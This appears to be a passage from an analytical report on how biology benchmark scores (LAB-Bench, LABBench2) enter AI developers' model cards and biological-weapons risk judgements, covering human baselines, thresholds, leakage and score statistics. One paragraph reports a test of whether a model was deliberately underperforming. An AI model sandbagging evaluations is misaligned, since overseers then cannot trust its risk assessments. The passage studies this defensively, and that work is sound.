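The original subsets spare the model the work of finding the right figure or table. LABBench2 puts that work back in stages. For FigQA2 and TableQA2, Laurent and colleagues wrote new questions without answer options, 101 on figures and 100 on tables, and made three versions of each:

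- In the image version, the model gets the figure or table, as before, and writes an answer.
- In the paper version, it gets the whole paper as a PDF and has to find the right figure or table.
- In the retrieval version, it gets only the question and has to find the paper too.

The researchers told the question writers to make sure each question could be answered only from its figure or table. Otherwise, a model with the whole paper might find the answer in the text.

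Scores fell at each stage for both figures and tables. Laurent and colleagues were impressed by how well all the leading models read images given to them directly, especially tables. The retrieval version was much harder. Web search made models better at finding papers, but they still had serious difficulty extracting information from the figures.

An invented example shows how the three versions separate these abilities. Suppose a model reads the right figure correctly 80% of the time, finds that figure within its paper 90% of the time, and finds the right paper 75% of the time. It would score 80% on the image version, 80% × 90% = 72% on the paper version, and 72% × 75% = 54% on the retrieval version. Someone who saw only the 54% might conclude that the model was bad at reading figures, when its biggest weakness was finding the right paper.

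Comparing scores on FigQA and the image version of FigQA2 does not show how much harder the questions became without answer options. FigQA2's questions are all new, so a difference in scores could come from the questions or from the format. OpenAI kept the same questions when it rewrote ProtocolQA, so that comparison is more informative.

The version most relevant to risk depends on how someone uses the model. A person who already has the paper can paste in the figure, so the image version best indicates how much the model could help them. A model working through a research task alone has to do every step that the retrieval version tests.

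Laurent and colleagues use the retrieval version by default when they compare FigQA2 with other kinds of task. A developer that quotes a FigQA2 score without naming the version could therefore make a model seem much worse at reading figures than it is. Anthropic's June 2026 card has entries for both generations of the benchmark, with FigQA under multimodal tests and LABBench2 under life sciences.

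## The human scores used for comparison

Most comparisons between models and people on LAB-Bench use FutureHouse's 2024 human scores, including those by Anthropic, xAI and the US and UK institutes. OpenAI collected its own scores for the open-ended version of ProtocolQA. The typical scientist in OpenAI's group scored 42% on that version, while FutureHouse's testers scored 79% on the multiple-choice version, so "human level" on ProtocolQA can refer to very different scores.

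### How FutureHouse tested people

FutureHouse's testers were PhD-level scientists, according to Igor Ivanov, who made BioLP-Bench, a similar test. In a comment on *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, Ivanov said he could only afford graduate students for his own test and doubted that the two groups were comparable. xAI later listed both groups' scores, 79% on ProtocolQA and 38% on BioLP-Bench, in one column headed "Human Baseline", so a reader could easily assume that the same kind of expert had taken both tests.

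The reply to Ivanov was that BioLP-Bench might be twice as hard, because o1-preview had also scored about half as much on it. That seems right, but it does not show how much of the gap between the human scores came from the questions and how much from the people. The reply also mentioned that it was unknown how much time each group had.

Rodriques wrote that the human testers could use any tools they had except AI chat tools. This helped most with the database, literature and DNA questions. ProtocolQA and FigQA do not require tools, but a tester could still have looked up the correct version of a faulty protocol online, which a model without web search could not do.

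Neither Rodriques's announcement nor xAI's cards give details of how many people took part, how many questions each answered or how long they had. Without these details, readers cannot judge how reliable the human scores are. A score from three people, for example, is much less reliable than one from thirty.

The published human score on CloningScenarios is 60%. The full set had 41 questions, so 24 right answers would give 59% and 25 would give 61%. FutureHouse therefore probably averaged the results of several people or left out at least one question.

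### Declined and skipped questions

The testers could decline a question, just as the models could. On ProtocolQA, they had an accuracy of 79% and a precision of 87%, so they answered about 91% of the questions (79 ÷ 87) and declined the other 9%. Declined questions are counted as wrong in the accuracy figure.

This puts people at a slight disadvantage against a model that always guesses. If each question had four options besides "Insufficient information", random guesses on the declined questions would have raised the human score by about two points, to 81%. Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 both scored 79%, so they would have fallen slightly below the human score instead of matching it.

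Skipping was a much bigger problem on CloningScenarios, where answering all 41 questions at ten minutes each would take nearly seven hours. This is why Rodriques warned that the human score there may be too low.

How much the skipped questions lowered the human score depends on how FutureHouse counted them, which the announcement does not explain. If the testers skipped a quarter of the questions and got 80% of the rest right, counting skipped questions as wrong would give a score of 75% × 80% = 60%, the same as the published number. The testers would then look only moderately good at cloning, even though they solved most of the problems they attempted.

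If FutureHouse left out the skipped questions instead, 60% would be the testers' accuracy on the questions they attempted. Those were probably the easier ones, so 60% could overstate their accuracy on the full set. Rodriques's warning suggests that skipping lowered the score, but the testers may also have hurried through questions they did answer.

The uncertainty affects claims that models have overtaken experts. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* covers 27 models and eight tests, and reports that the best models beat the published expert scores on three of the tests without using tools. Only one of the three, CloningScenarios, is part of LAB-Bench, and its human score is the least reliable in that benchmark.

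That study puts different tests on one scale with this formula:

(model accuracy − expert accuracy) ÷ (1 − expert accuracy)

A result of 0 means the model matched the experts' score, and 1 means it answered every question correctly. With an expert score of 60%, a model that scores 67% on cloning gets 0.07 ÷ 0.40 = 0.18, modestly above the experts. If specialists who took their time would have scored 80%, the same model gets −0.13 ÷ 0.20 = −0.65, far below them.

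Rodriques expected this problem to get worse and suggested that a human baseline may stop being meaningful for harder tasks. On a long enough question, the score partly measures how much effort someone is willing to put into the test. A scientist with a real cloning project would have more reason to finish the work.

### The human column in xAI's cards

xAI printed FutureHouse's scores next to its own in the cards for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20.

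| Subset | Human accuracy | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| FigQA | 77% | 34% | 66% |
| CloningScenarios | 60% | 46% | 67% |

In the text of the Grok 4.20 card, xAI still says the model scores below people on cloning, probably because it reused a sentence from the Grok 4.1 card. xAI also names FigQA as the main improvement since Grok 4 and doesn't mention the 22-point rise in cloning, so it seems more likely that xAI overlooked the new score than that it had a reason to distrust it.

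xAI also named FigQA as the main improvement since Grok 4, without mentioning that the cloning score had risen by 22 points.

The table's numbers are correct, but they are weak evidence that Grok 4.20 is better than a biologist at planning cloning experiments. Its lead is about two questions out of 33, and the human score may be too low. It would have been fair to say that Grok 4.20 scored about the same as FutureHouse's testers.

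In both cards, xAI warned that the human scores probably underestimate experts who have worked in a question's specific area. This is plausible because laboratory biology has many specialities. Someone who grows human cells every day may never have purified a protein, and would do worse on a protein question than a colleague who purifies proteins every week. The average human score over all the questions is therefore lower than the score of a team that gave each question to the right specialist.

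The warning applies to all three subsets, but probably least to FigQA, where the answer is in the picture. On the other two, a model that matches the human score may still perform well below a specialist. The comparison can still help in judging risk, because a beginner with a failed experiment is more likely to know one general biologist than a specialist for every step, so a model as good as the general biologist could really help.

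### OpenAI's 19 scientists

OpenAI could not use FutureHouse's human score of 79% for its open-ended ProtocolQA questions, because the people FutureHouse tested had seen the answer options. It compared its models with its own group of 19 PhD scientists instead. Their median score was 42%. Their "consensus" score was 57% in the December 2024 card, but OpenAI changed it to 54% in February 2025 and has used that figure since.

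The open-ended version is much harder than the multiple-choice one. The median scientist scored 37 points below FutureHouse's testers, who scored 79% with answer options. The o1-preview model lost at least 39 points when OpenAI removed the options. The human comparison is rough because the two tests used different people and FutureHouse's score includes hidden questions. But it suggests that the missing options, or the marking of written answers, lowered people's scores about as much as the model's. Without the human scores, readers could have taken o1-preview's drop as proof that it had only been good at eliminating options.

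The cards leave out much of the information needed to judge the human scores. OpenAI does not state which fields the scientists worked in, whether they could search the web, how long they had or whether each answered all 108 questions. It also does not state whether the same marker graded the scientists and the models. If a person marked the scientists generously and software marked the models strictly, part of the gap in scores would come from the marking.

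The small number of people also adds uncertainty. With 19 scores, the usual 95% interval for a median runs roughly from the fifth-lowest score to the fifth-highest. OpenAI has not published the individual scores, so nobody outside the company can calculate that interval. Another group of 19 could have had a median several points away from 42%, which matters because several OpenAI models have scored within a few points of 42%.

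### Consensus and median

The median expert is the scientist in the middle when OpenAI ranks all 19 by score, so nine others did at least as well.

The consensus score describes the experts as a group, but OpenAI does not define it. One natural definition counts a question as right if most of the experts got it right. Here is an invented example with five experts and five questions.

| Question | Experts who got it right | Did most get it right? |
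|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | Yes |
| 2 | A, D, E | Yes |
| 3 | B, C, D | Yes |
| 4 | E | No |
| 5 | Nobody | No |

Each expert got two of the five questions right, so the median is 40%. The group got three right, so the consensus is 60%. The consensus is higher than any one expert's score because the experts make their mistakes on different questions. A model that averaged 50% over several runs would score above every expert but below the consensus.

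This is much like the vote over 32 answers that OpenAI used for its own models in September 2024. Such a vote is easy with multiple-choice questions, because people who agree pick the same letter. With written answers, someone has to decide whether "use colder alcohol" and "chill the ethanol first" are the same answer. OpenAI could instead have let the experts discuss each question, or used some other rule.

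If the consensus score is a share of 108 questions, the drop from 57% to 54% is only four questions, from 62 to 58. A new rule for ties could cause that drop without changing the median.

If the consensus counts questions that most experts got right, then most of them failed to match the answer key on 50 of the 108 questions. Some of those questions may be very hard, but OpenAI describes the planted errors as "egregious", and it would be odd for most scientists with laboratory experience to miss so many of them. This is another reason to suspect that some of the keys exclude good answers.

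Whether a model outperforms OpenAI's human experts can depend on whether it is compared with the median expert score or the consensus score. In its April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI found that a version of o3 with web browsing and without the usual training to refuse scored above the median expert but below the consensus. All the other versions scored below both. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 44.1% in August 2026, also falls between the two.

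The median is the more natural comparison for judging whether a model could replace one human adviser. The consensus score is much higher, and most of the scientists probably could not reach it on their own. It may suit a developer that wants to know whether a model has outperformed practically everyone, but a model can be dangerous well before that.

OpenAI has also used a third measure, the score of the 80th-percentile expert, who did better than about four-fifths of the group. In 2026 it gave this score as 54% on ProtocolQA Open-Ended, the same as the consensus score. OpenAI may have given one result two different names. The two scores could also match by chance, but they differ on OpenAI's multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, where the consensus is 80% and the 80th-percentile expert scored 63%.

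### Which cards print a human score

OpenAI's written accounts later stopped giving the median. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking* card (March 2026) and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) compare the models only with the 54% consensus. The table shows the human scores in the text or tables of selected cards, leaving out any that appear only in charts.

| Date | Developer and model | LAB-Bench test | Human score |
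|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI, o1-preview and o1-mini | ProtocolQA, CloningScenarios | None |
| December 2024 | OpenAI, o1 | ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Consensus 57%, median 42% |
| February 2025 | OpenAI, deep research | ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Consensus 54%, median 42% |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Consensus 54%, median 42% |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Four subsets | Comparison without a number |
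| November 2025 | xAI, Grok 4.1 | ProtocolQA, FigQA, CloningScenarios | 79%, 77%, 60% |
| March 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking | ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Consensus 54% |
| April 2026 | xAI, Grok 4.20 | ProtocolQA, FigQA, CloningScenarios | 79%, 77%, 60% |
| May 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Instant | ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Consensus 54% |
| July 2026 | xAI, Grok 4.5 | Pooled questions, ProtocolQA Open-Ended | None |
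| August 2026 | xAI, Grok 4.6 | Pooled questions, ProtocolQA Open-Ended | None |

The March and May cards show that every model scored below the consensus, but not whether any had passed the median. Leaving out the median probably made no difference for GPT-5.5, which scored 37.3% in the June card, but it would matter for a model scoring in the low or middle forties.

In its written comparisons, Anthropic describes models as "close to" or "above" the human score without stating that score, so a reader has to find FutureHouse's result to learn what it was. But in its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic compared the model's FigQA result with the experts' 77%.

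xAI dropped the human column when it changed its tests for Grok 4.5. In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI compares the two models only with each other. There was no ready-made human score for its pooled questions on protocols, sequences and cloning, but xAI could have combined FutureHouse's scores for the three subsets, using the same weights as for the models.

A human score for xAI's version of ProtocolQA Open-Ended would be harder to get. Grok 4.5's 87.0% is far above the 42% and 54% that OpenAI gives for scientists, but xAI would need to mark the scientists' answers the same way as the model's to find out whether the model beats them.

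## How the scores entered conclusions about risk

A LAB-Bench score affects a conclusion about risk only through a rule for which scores are concerning. Anthropic had the clearest rule, and dropped it in the same card where a model probably met it for the first time. OpenAI began without a threshold and later set one for ProtocolQA Open-Ended. At both companies, other tests seem to have mattered more than LAB-Bench to the final decision.

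### Anthropic's all-four rule

In 2025, Anthropic set a single threshold that required a model to match or beat the human score on all four subsets it used. Claude Opus 4 did so on ProtocolQA, SeqQA and CloningScenarios but fell far short on FigQA, so it did not reach the threshold.

Anthropic released Opus 4 with its stricter protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had not established that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a weapon. Anthropic later explained that better results on its tests meant it could no longer confidently rule this out. The table shows five of those tests.

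| Test | Threshold | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial of help with planning | Plans score 5 times as high with the model (up to 2.8 times is acceptable) | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.83 and 0.72 |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the experts' average | Above |
| Knowledge questions about weapons | As good as experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| LAB-Bench | Human level on all four subsets | Three of four |

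Anthropic considered the planning result too close to 2.8 to be reassuring. In explaining its decision, it also cited the virology tasks, the model's use of tools and the concerns of outside experts who had questioned the model, but it did not mention LAB-Bench. The decision would almost certainly have been the same if Opus 4 had been better at reading figures.

LAB-Bench may have mattered more for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although that model also missed the threshold because of one subset. Anthropic ran no trials with people and brought in no outside experts for this model. It compared the model's results on automated tests, including LAB-Bench, with those of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, which already had ASL-3 protections. Because the results were similar, it concluded that Sonnet 4.5 needed the same protections. LAB-Bench scores could therefore support a decision to add protections even though no model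 had reached the threshold.

The all-four rule makes sense for a developer that wants to be sure a model is as good as an expert on every subset. It makes less sense for ruling out danger, because one weak subset is enough to keep a model below the threshold, even if that subset tests a skill, such as reading bar charts, that a beginner struggling to keep cells alive does not need.

Claude Opus 4.5 shows how lopsided the result could be. Anthropic kept the same threshold in that model's card and published all four scores.

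| Subset | Claude Opus 4.5 | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 90.7% | 12 points above |
| CloningScenarios | 75.8% | 16 points above |
| SeqQA | 85.2% | Above |
| FigQA | 69.2% | 8 points below |

These scores are closer to an upper limit than to an average, because Anthropic generally reported the best results from several versions of the model, with and without safety training. Even so, it is odd that the model counted as below the threshold when it fell short only on the subset least related to laboratory work.

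The rule also depended on how Anthropic ran the test, because it applied to a "well-elicited" model, meaning one tested in a way that brings out its full ability. For example, a tool for cropping images raised Opus 4.5's score on FigQA by about 13 points.

### What happened when FigQA stopped being the weak spot

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on FigQA with the cropping tool, just above the human score of 77%. Its predecessor had already passed the other three subsets, so Opus 4.6 probably satisfied the rule. But Anthropic reported the FigQA score as a measure of general capability, and its list of biological risk tests no longer included the four subsets.

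Anthropic said it left out tests that had "saturated" while it was testing Opus 4.5 and could no longer help to rule danger in or out. It did not name these tests, but comparing its lists for the two models shows that LAB-Bench and the knowledge questions about weapons are missing. None of the cards for Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reports that a model reached the LAB-Bench threshold.

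Anthropic gained little from the timing, although it looks bad. Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 protections, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model had met or crossed the thresholds on all but one of the remaining tests for that level, so a pass on LAB-Bench would not have added anything. The pass would also have been unreliable, since the model scored just below the human FigQA score when Anthropic retested it.

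Later that month, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 77.1% on FigQA, almost exactly the human score. Anthropic again reported this only as a capability.

### OpenAI's and xAI's thresholds

In September 2024, OpenAI did not say what LAB-Bench score it would have found worrying. This was common at the time. Ho and Berg found in 2025 that none of the individual tests from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta had a clear threshold. The companies defined danger in fairly similar ways, but they did not clearly link test scores to those definitions.

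By 2026, ProtocolQA Open-Ended was one of several tests behind OpenAI's High rating for biology. GPT-6 Astra did not reach the test's threshold. OpenAI has placed models in the High category despite low ProtocolQA scores, which seems right given the doubts about how it marks the written answers. Anthropic similarly added protections despite Opus 4's FigQA score.

xAI's rule is harder to pin down. xAI lists its pooled LAB-Bench score and ProtocolQA Open-Ended under "Biological and chemical capabilities and safeguards" in the Grok 4.6 card, whose main stated purpose is to show what the model can do and where it is most useful. Tests of whether the model refuses requests about weapons are in another part of the card. xAI gave a reason for a similar split in the hacking tests for Grok 4.5: the released model refuses most clearly harmful requests, so its ability and its safeguards need separate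 numbers.

Grok 4.6 scored 80.7% on the pooled questions. Any threshold under which this score counted as safe would have to be higher than that, and so above the human scores on protocols (79%) and cloning (60%). Such a threshold would be hard to defend, because a model could be as good as a trained biologist at both without reaching it.

### When a low score rules out danger

Righetti argued that the test results did not support OpenAI's 2024 conclusion that o1-preview could not meaningfully help beginners with hands-on work. A test can rule out danger only if it is clearly easier than the dangerous task and the model clearly fails it.

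Swimming illustrates what easy and hard tests can show. Someone who cannot swim one length of a pool cannot swim across the English Channel, so failing the pool test rules a person out, but passing it, even easily, does not show that they could swim the Channel. Someone who fails to win an Olympic sprint might still be able to swim the Channel, because the sprint is a hard test of a different ability.

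Righetti's two conditions give different results for the two LAB-Bench subsets that OpenAI used.

| Subset | Clearly easier than helping a beginner? | Did o1-preview clearly fail? |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Probably | No (81%, against 79% for people) |
| CloningScenarios | No | Fairly clearly (39%, against 60% for people) |

ProtocolQA is multiple choice, and finding an error in a written protocol is one of the easier laboratory skills. A clear failure by o1-preview would therefore have been good evidence that it could not coach a beginner, but it did about as well as experts who could search the web.

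A model could fail CloningScenarios and still give useful guidance in the laboratory. The test's questions are intricate, and experts needed special software and up to an hour to answer each one. The questions also have little to do with troubleshooting.

OpenAI's third piece of evidence was a tacit-knowledge test that is not part of LAB-Bench. It had no expert score for comparison, so nobody could tell whether o1-preview's score of 69% was a failure.

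The score a model gets working alone may also understate what a person could do with it. A beginner can split a cloning problem into small questions, check the answers and ask again. Righetti gave the example of a set of long biology questions. GPT-4o seemed to score close to zero on them by itself, but beginners who used it improved from 20–30% to 50–70%. The figures came from different OpenAI reports, and Righetti warned that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the marking between reports.

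OpenAI never presented the questions as a full substitute for the laboratory tests it was developing, though it released the model before those tests were finished. Righetti concluded only that the questions could not settle whether o1-preview was dangerous, and did not claim that it was.

Anthropic later included much of this reasoning in its own definitions. A "rule-out" test can show that a model lacks an ability. If the model passes, the test is no longer useful for that purpose, but the result does not prove that the model is dangerous. Proving that requires a "rule-in" test, which usually has a higher threshold.

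The open-ended version of ProtocolQA does not solve Righetti's problem. OpenAI's recent models score close to the median scientist on it, although their scores look like failures. It is also harder than the multiple-choice version, so it is less clear that answering its questions is easier than coaching a beginner.

A low score is reassuring only if the model was not deliberately underperforming. To check for this in Opus 4.6, Anthropic identified patterns inside the model linked to recognising a test or refusing a request, and suppressed them while the model answered LAB-Bench's ProtocolQA and CloningScenarios questions. If the model had been underperforming, its scores might have risen, but they did not change significantly. This is mild evidence that LAB-Bench scores reflect what the model can do, though the experiment would miss any underperformance that worked through other patterns.

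### Artificial errors and public protocols

Ho and Berg object that ProtocolQA's planted errors may be unrealistic and that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. Their objection is strongest when the model already knows the original protocol. In the earlier yeast example, a model that had memorised the usual protocol could notice that 65 °C should be 30 °C without working out why the broth stayed clear. In a real laboratory, the protocol is often correct and the fault is somewhere else. The yeast may have been dead when it arrived, or the incubator may be hotter than its display shows. A beginner would then need help even with the correct protocol, so troubleshooting skill matters even though ProtocolQA tests it imperfectly.

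The objection also applies more strongly to high scores than to low ones. A model that cannot find an obvious planted error is unlikely to diagnose a subtle real one, but a model that finds nearly all of them may only be good at spotting differences from published text. Ho and Berg similarly argue that poor results on biology benchmarks are a good sign, while good results are highly ambiguous. Poor results on the open-ended version still need some care, because narrow answer keys may be lowering the scores.

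Ho and Berg considered SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test much more informative. Its questions cover practical problems in virology, and its writers tried to make the answers impossible to find online. Expert virologists averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own areas, even with internet access. This difficulty makes a high score more worrying, but a low score is poor evidence that a model is safe, because the model could still know more than a beginner.

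The developers admit some of this uncertainty. Anthropic wrote that it did not know how much hands-on skill matters compared with theory, and that some experts think tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than people claim. It was also unsure how improvement on a test translates into real help for an attacker, and used a probabilistic model for its best estimates.

Ho and Berg largely agreed with Anthropic's decision on Opus 4. They thought the tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but were too weak to rule it out, and that this was enough to justify precautions.

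### The mismatch with BioLP-Bench

Ivanov pointed out in 2024 that ProtocolQA results sometimes disagreed with those of BioLP-Bench, a troubleshooting test. If ProtocolQA also measures troubleshooting, its results should roughly agree with those of other troubleshooting tests.

| Model | ProtocolQA | BioLP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original version) | 48% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 17% |

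The two models were close on ProtocolQA, but GPT-4o scored more than twice as high on BioLP-Bench. Ivanov wrote that no one knew what caused the difference, and worried that the tests might not measure what people thought they did.

Guessing explains part of why the models' scores are closer together than on BioLP-Bench. Correcting for guesses among four options lowers the scores from 48% and 53% to about 31% and 37%, but they are still much closer together than on BioLP-Bench.

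Sampling error could explain more of the mismatch between ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench. The gap between the models on ProtocolQA is 5 points, with a margin of error of roughly 13 points on 108 questions, so the true gap could easily be 10 points, as it was on BioLP-Bench. Ratios also exaggerate differences between low scores, and GPT-4o scored higher on both tests. The mismatch is a reason not to treat a single protocol test as a measure of troubleshooting in general, but results from two models are not enough to show that the tests measure different things.

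These results are now mainly of historical interest, since newer models have passed the expert average on BioLP-Bench.

### Leaked answers

Newer models have had more chances to learn the answers to LAB-Bench's public questions in training. Anthropic warned in the Sonnet 4.6 card that information related to many of its tests is available online and may have been in the model's training data, which ran to May 2025.

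A leak can raise a model's score a lot. Suppose a model can work out 60 of the 108 ProtocolQA questions and has memorised the answers to half of the other 48. It gets 84 right, or 78%, which makes it look about as good as the human testers. Without the leak it would have scored 56%, well below them.

Memorised answers can only make a model look more capable than it is, so this error is on the cautious side if the developer only wants to rule out danger. A clear failure on a leaked test is still informative, but a pass is easy to dismiss because the model may have memorised the answers.

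Some of Sonnet 4.5's attempts at one of Anthropic's computational biology tasks scored above the threshold. Anthropic judged that this was probably due to leaked data. That explanation is plausible, but high scores are no longer a convincing warning once a developer has a good reason to discount them.

Leaked answers are more of a problem when a developer compares one model with another, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4.5. If the older model had been trained on more of the answers than the newer model, the newer model would look weaker by comparison than it was.

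Developers can catch some leaks by reading what a model did during a test. In one web-search test of Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic counted 12 answers as wrong because the model might have found them in leaked material online, which lowered the score from 83.6% to 82.6%. This method works less well for answers learned in training, because the model may give the right letter with no sign of where it came from.

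### Saturated tests and their replacements

Saturation is the other main reason for replacing LAB-Bench. OpenAI's and xAI's published scores on multiple-choice ProtocolQA had levelled off at around 80%, which could have meant that the remaining questions were faulty. Opus 4.5 scored 90.7%, answering 98 of the 108 questions correctly and leaving only ten on which a later model could improve. Its score shows that a model could find or memorise the answers to at least half of the questions remaining at the 80% level.

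Developers and critics do not always mean the same thing by "saturated". Anthropic applied the word to the Virology Capabilities Test because models had passed the human score. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best result at the time was only 43.8%. Once models outscore humans on a test, it can no longer rule out danger, even if they still get half the questions wrong, but it can still show which of two models is better. The multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA is now close to useless for either purpose.

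Some developers keep such tests anyway. Ho and Berg suggest this may be because existing questions are easy to run and allow comparisons between models. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic acknowledged that the virology questions were no longer valid for ruling out danger, but said it kept them to compare models.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on outside experts' assessments and trials with people. In one trial, PhD-level scientists used the model to write a protocol for making a difficult virus. Their protocols averaged 6.6 critical failures out of a possible 18, and an average below 1.8 would have counted as a warning sign. The trial is closer to the real danger than a question about a planted error, although it tests written plans and not laboratory work.

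Such trials are also hard to compare. Anthropic lowered the warning level from 4.5 failures after consulting experts, which made the warning harder to trigger. Participants had two days in the Opus 4 trial, four in the Opus 4.5 trial and three in the Opus 4.6 trial, so some of the difference between models could come from the time available.

The question developers need to answer has also changed. By July 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5 as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not new ones. LAB-Bench's questions about routine protocols and cloning were most useful while it was unclear whether models had the capabilities relevant to known weapons. The questions are much too easy for scores on them to rule out capabilities relevant to new weapons.

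## Comparing actual pairs of scores

Grok 4.20 scored 32 points higher than Grok 4.1 on FigQA and 21 points higher on CloningScenarios. The FigQA gain is much too large to be chance, but the CloningScenarios gain could be, because that test has only 33 questions. When two scores come from different companies, or from cards published months apart, the test conditions may also differ, and in some pairs this affects the scores more than the difference between the models does.

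### What two scores must share

Two LAB-Bench scores are fully comparable only if the testers used the same questions, answer format, marking, sampling method and tools, and treated refusals and declined questions the same way. Few pairs from different developers meet all these conditions. The table shows roughly how much each condition can matter.

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer format | o1-preview fell from 81% to below 42% on ProtocolQA when OpenAI removed the options. |
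| Marking | The same invented set of written answers scored 42% with a strict marker and 83% with a lenient one. |
| Sampling | In an invented example, a vote over 32 answers raised a score from 44% to about 60%. |
| Tools | A cropping tool raised Claude Opus 4.6's FigQA score by 20 points. |
| Refusals | Counting refusals as right answers added 4 points to GPT-6 Astra's score on ProtocolQA Open-Ended. |

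Even tests with the same name can have different questions. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on the risks of a programming model called CWM, lists 82 questions for ProtocolQA. OpenAI used 108, and Meta does not explain the difference. A model that got 85 of the 108 right would score 79%. If the 26 missing questions included 15 of its 23 mistakes, it would get 74 of the 82 right and score 90%.

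A broken condition does not always ruin a comparison. For example, if the weaker model had tools and the stronger one did not, the scores probably understate the stronger model's lead. But developers often leave out the information readers need to judge this. They could publish more of it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found that 16 of the 23 details on the STREAM list were at least partly disclosed for at least one test in at least one model card, but the account of any one test usually included far fewer.

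### o1-preview and Grok 4.1 on ProtocolQA

OpenAI's o1-preview scored 81% on multiple-choice ProtocolQA, and xAI later reported 79% for Grok 4.1. Each score has its own sampling error, so the margin for the gap between them has to include both:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ *n*₂)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two scores, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of questions. With 108 questions each, this gives

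1.96 × √(0.81 × 0.19 ÷ 108 + 0.79 × 0.21 ÷ 108) = 0.107, or about 11 points.

Grok 4.1 scored 2 points lower than o1-preview, and the interval for the difference (Grok 4.1 minus o1-preview) runs from about −13 to +9 points. Grok 4.1 could therefore be a real improvement despite its lower score. The scores do not show which model was better, or that the two were equally good.

The margin covers only chance in which questions are on the test. It doesn't account for differences in set-up, such as OpenAI's vote over 32 answers, which may have helped o1-preview a little, or xAI's removal of safeguards.

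### Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20

Two models from one company should be easier to compare. On FigQA, Grok 4.1 scored 34% and Grok 4.20 scored 66%, each on 181 questions:

1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 181 + 0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 181) = 0.098, or about 10 points.

The gain is more than three times the margin. On CloningScenarios, with scores of 46% and 67% on 33 questions, the margin is

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 33 + 0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 33) = 0.234, or about 23 points.

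The 21-point gain is just inside the margin. The interval runs from −2 to +44 points, so the evidence is compatible with no improvement and with a very large one. The best single estimate is still 21 points, so falling inside the margin does not mean there was no improvement.

Both calculations assume that xAI tested the two models in the same way. There is a small reason to doubt this. xAI reported Grok 4's score on the Virology Capabilities Test as 60% in November 2025 but 55% in April 2026, presumably because it had rerun the test or changed how it calculated the score. Grok 4's three LAB-Bench scores are the same in both cards, so xAI may have copied them from the older card and tested only Grok 4.20 with the newer set-up.

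A change that shifts scores by five points would make little difference to the FigQA result, but it would matter for CloningScenarios, where the gain is already uncertain. A new tool could matter for both, and it is unclear whether Grok 4.20 had any tools on these questions.

### What results for each question would add

The two Grok models answered the same 33 cloning questions, but the formula above is meant for models that answered separately drawn sets of questions. A question that both models got right, or both got wrong, gives no information about which is better. McNemar's test, a test for paired results, therefore uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

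Suppose Grok 4.1 got 15 questions right and Grok 4.20 got 22. That difference of seven could come from several different splits of the questions that only one model got right. If the models were equally good, each of those questions would be like a coin toss. The last column shows how often coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven, in either direction.

| Only Grok 4.20 right | Only Grok 4.1 right | Chance of such an uneven split |
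|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1.6% |
| 8 | 1 | 3.9% |
| 9 | 2 | 6.5% |
| 12 | 5 | 14% |

By the usual 5% standard, the first two rows would count as evidence of an improvement and the last two would not. The last row shows the case where the models' right answers overlap only by chance, with 15 × 22 ÷ 33 = 10 questions in common. Two models from one family probably share more right answers than that, so a real improvement is likely.

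xAI could settle the matter by publishing a list of 33 ticks and crosses for each model. The questions are already public and the list would not contain the answers, so it is hard to see what harm it could do. The developers' cards have no such lists.

Some comparisons would be inconclusive even with more detail. o1-preview and Grok 4.1 were two or three questions apart on ProtocolQA. Even if the models differed on only three questions and o1-preview got all three right, that would be weak evidence that it was better, because two equally good models would produce a split that one-sided a quarter of the time.

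### Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.20

Anthropic published percentages for Claude Opus 4.5, which makes a comparison with xAI possible. On ProtocolQA, Opus 4.5 scored 90.7% and Grok 4.20 scored 79%:

1.96 × √(0.907 × 0.093 ÷ 108 + 0.79 × 0.21 ÷ 108) = 0.094, or about 9 points.

The gap is almost 12 points, so chance in which questions were asked probably doesn't explain it. But Anthropic generally reported the best result from several versions of the model, which raises the score even when the versions are equally good. If there were four equally good versions and their scores typically varied by two points from run to run, the highest would be about two points above the average. Subtracting that leaves a gap of just under 10 points, barely outside the margin of error. Opus 4.5 was probably better at these questions, though its lead may be smaller than the reported scores suggest.

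The FigQA result is much less stable. Anthropic later reported two scores for Opus 4.5, and which model is ahead depends on which score is used.

| Claude Opus 4.5's set-up | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grok 4.20 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a cropping tool | 69.4% | 66% | Claude, by 3 points |
| Without tools | 56.6% | 66% | Grok, by 9 points |

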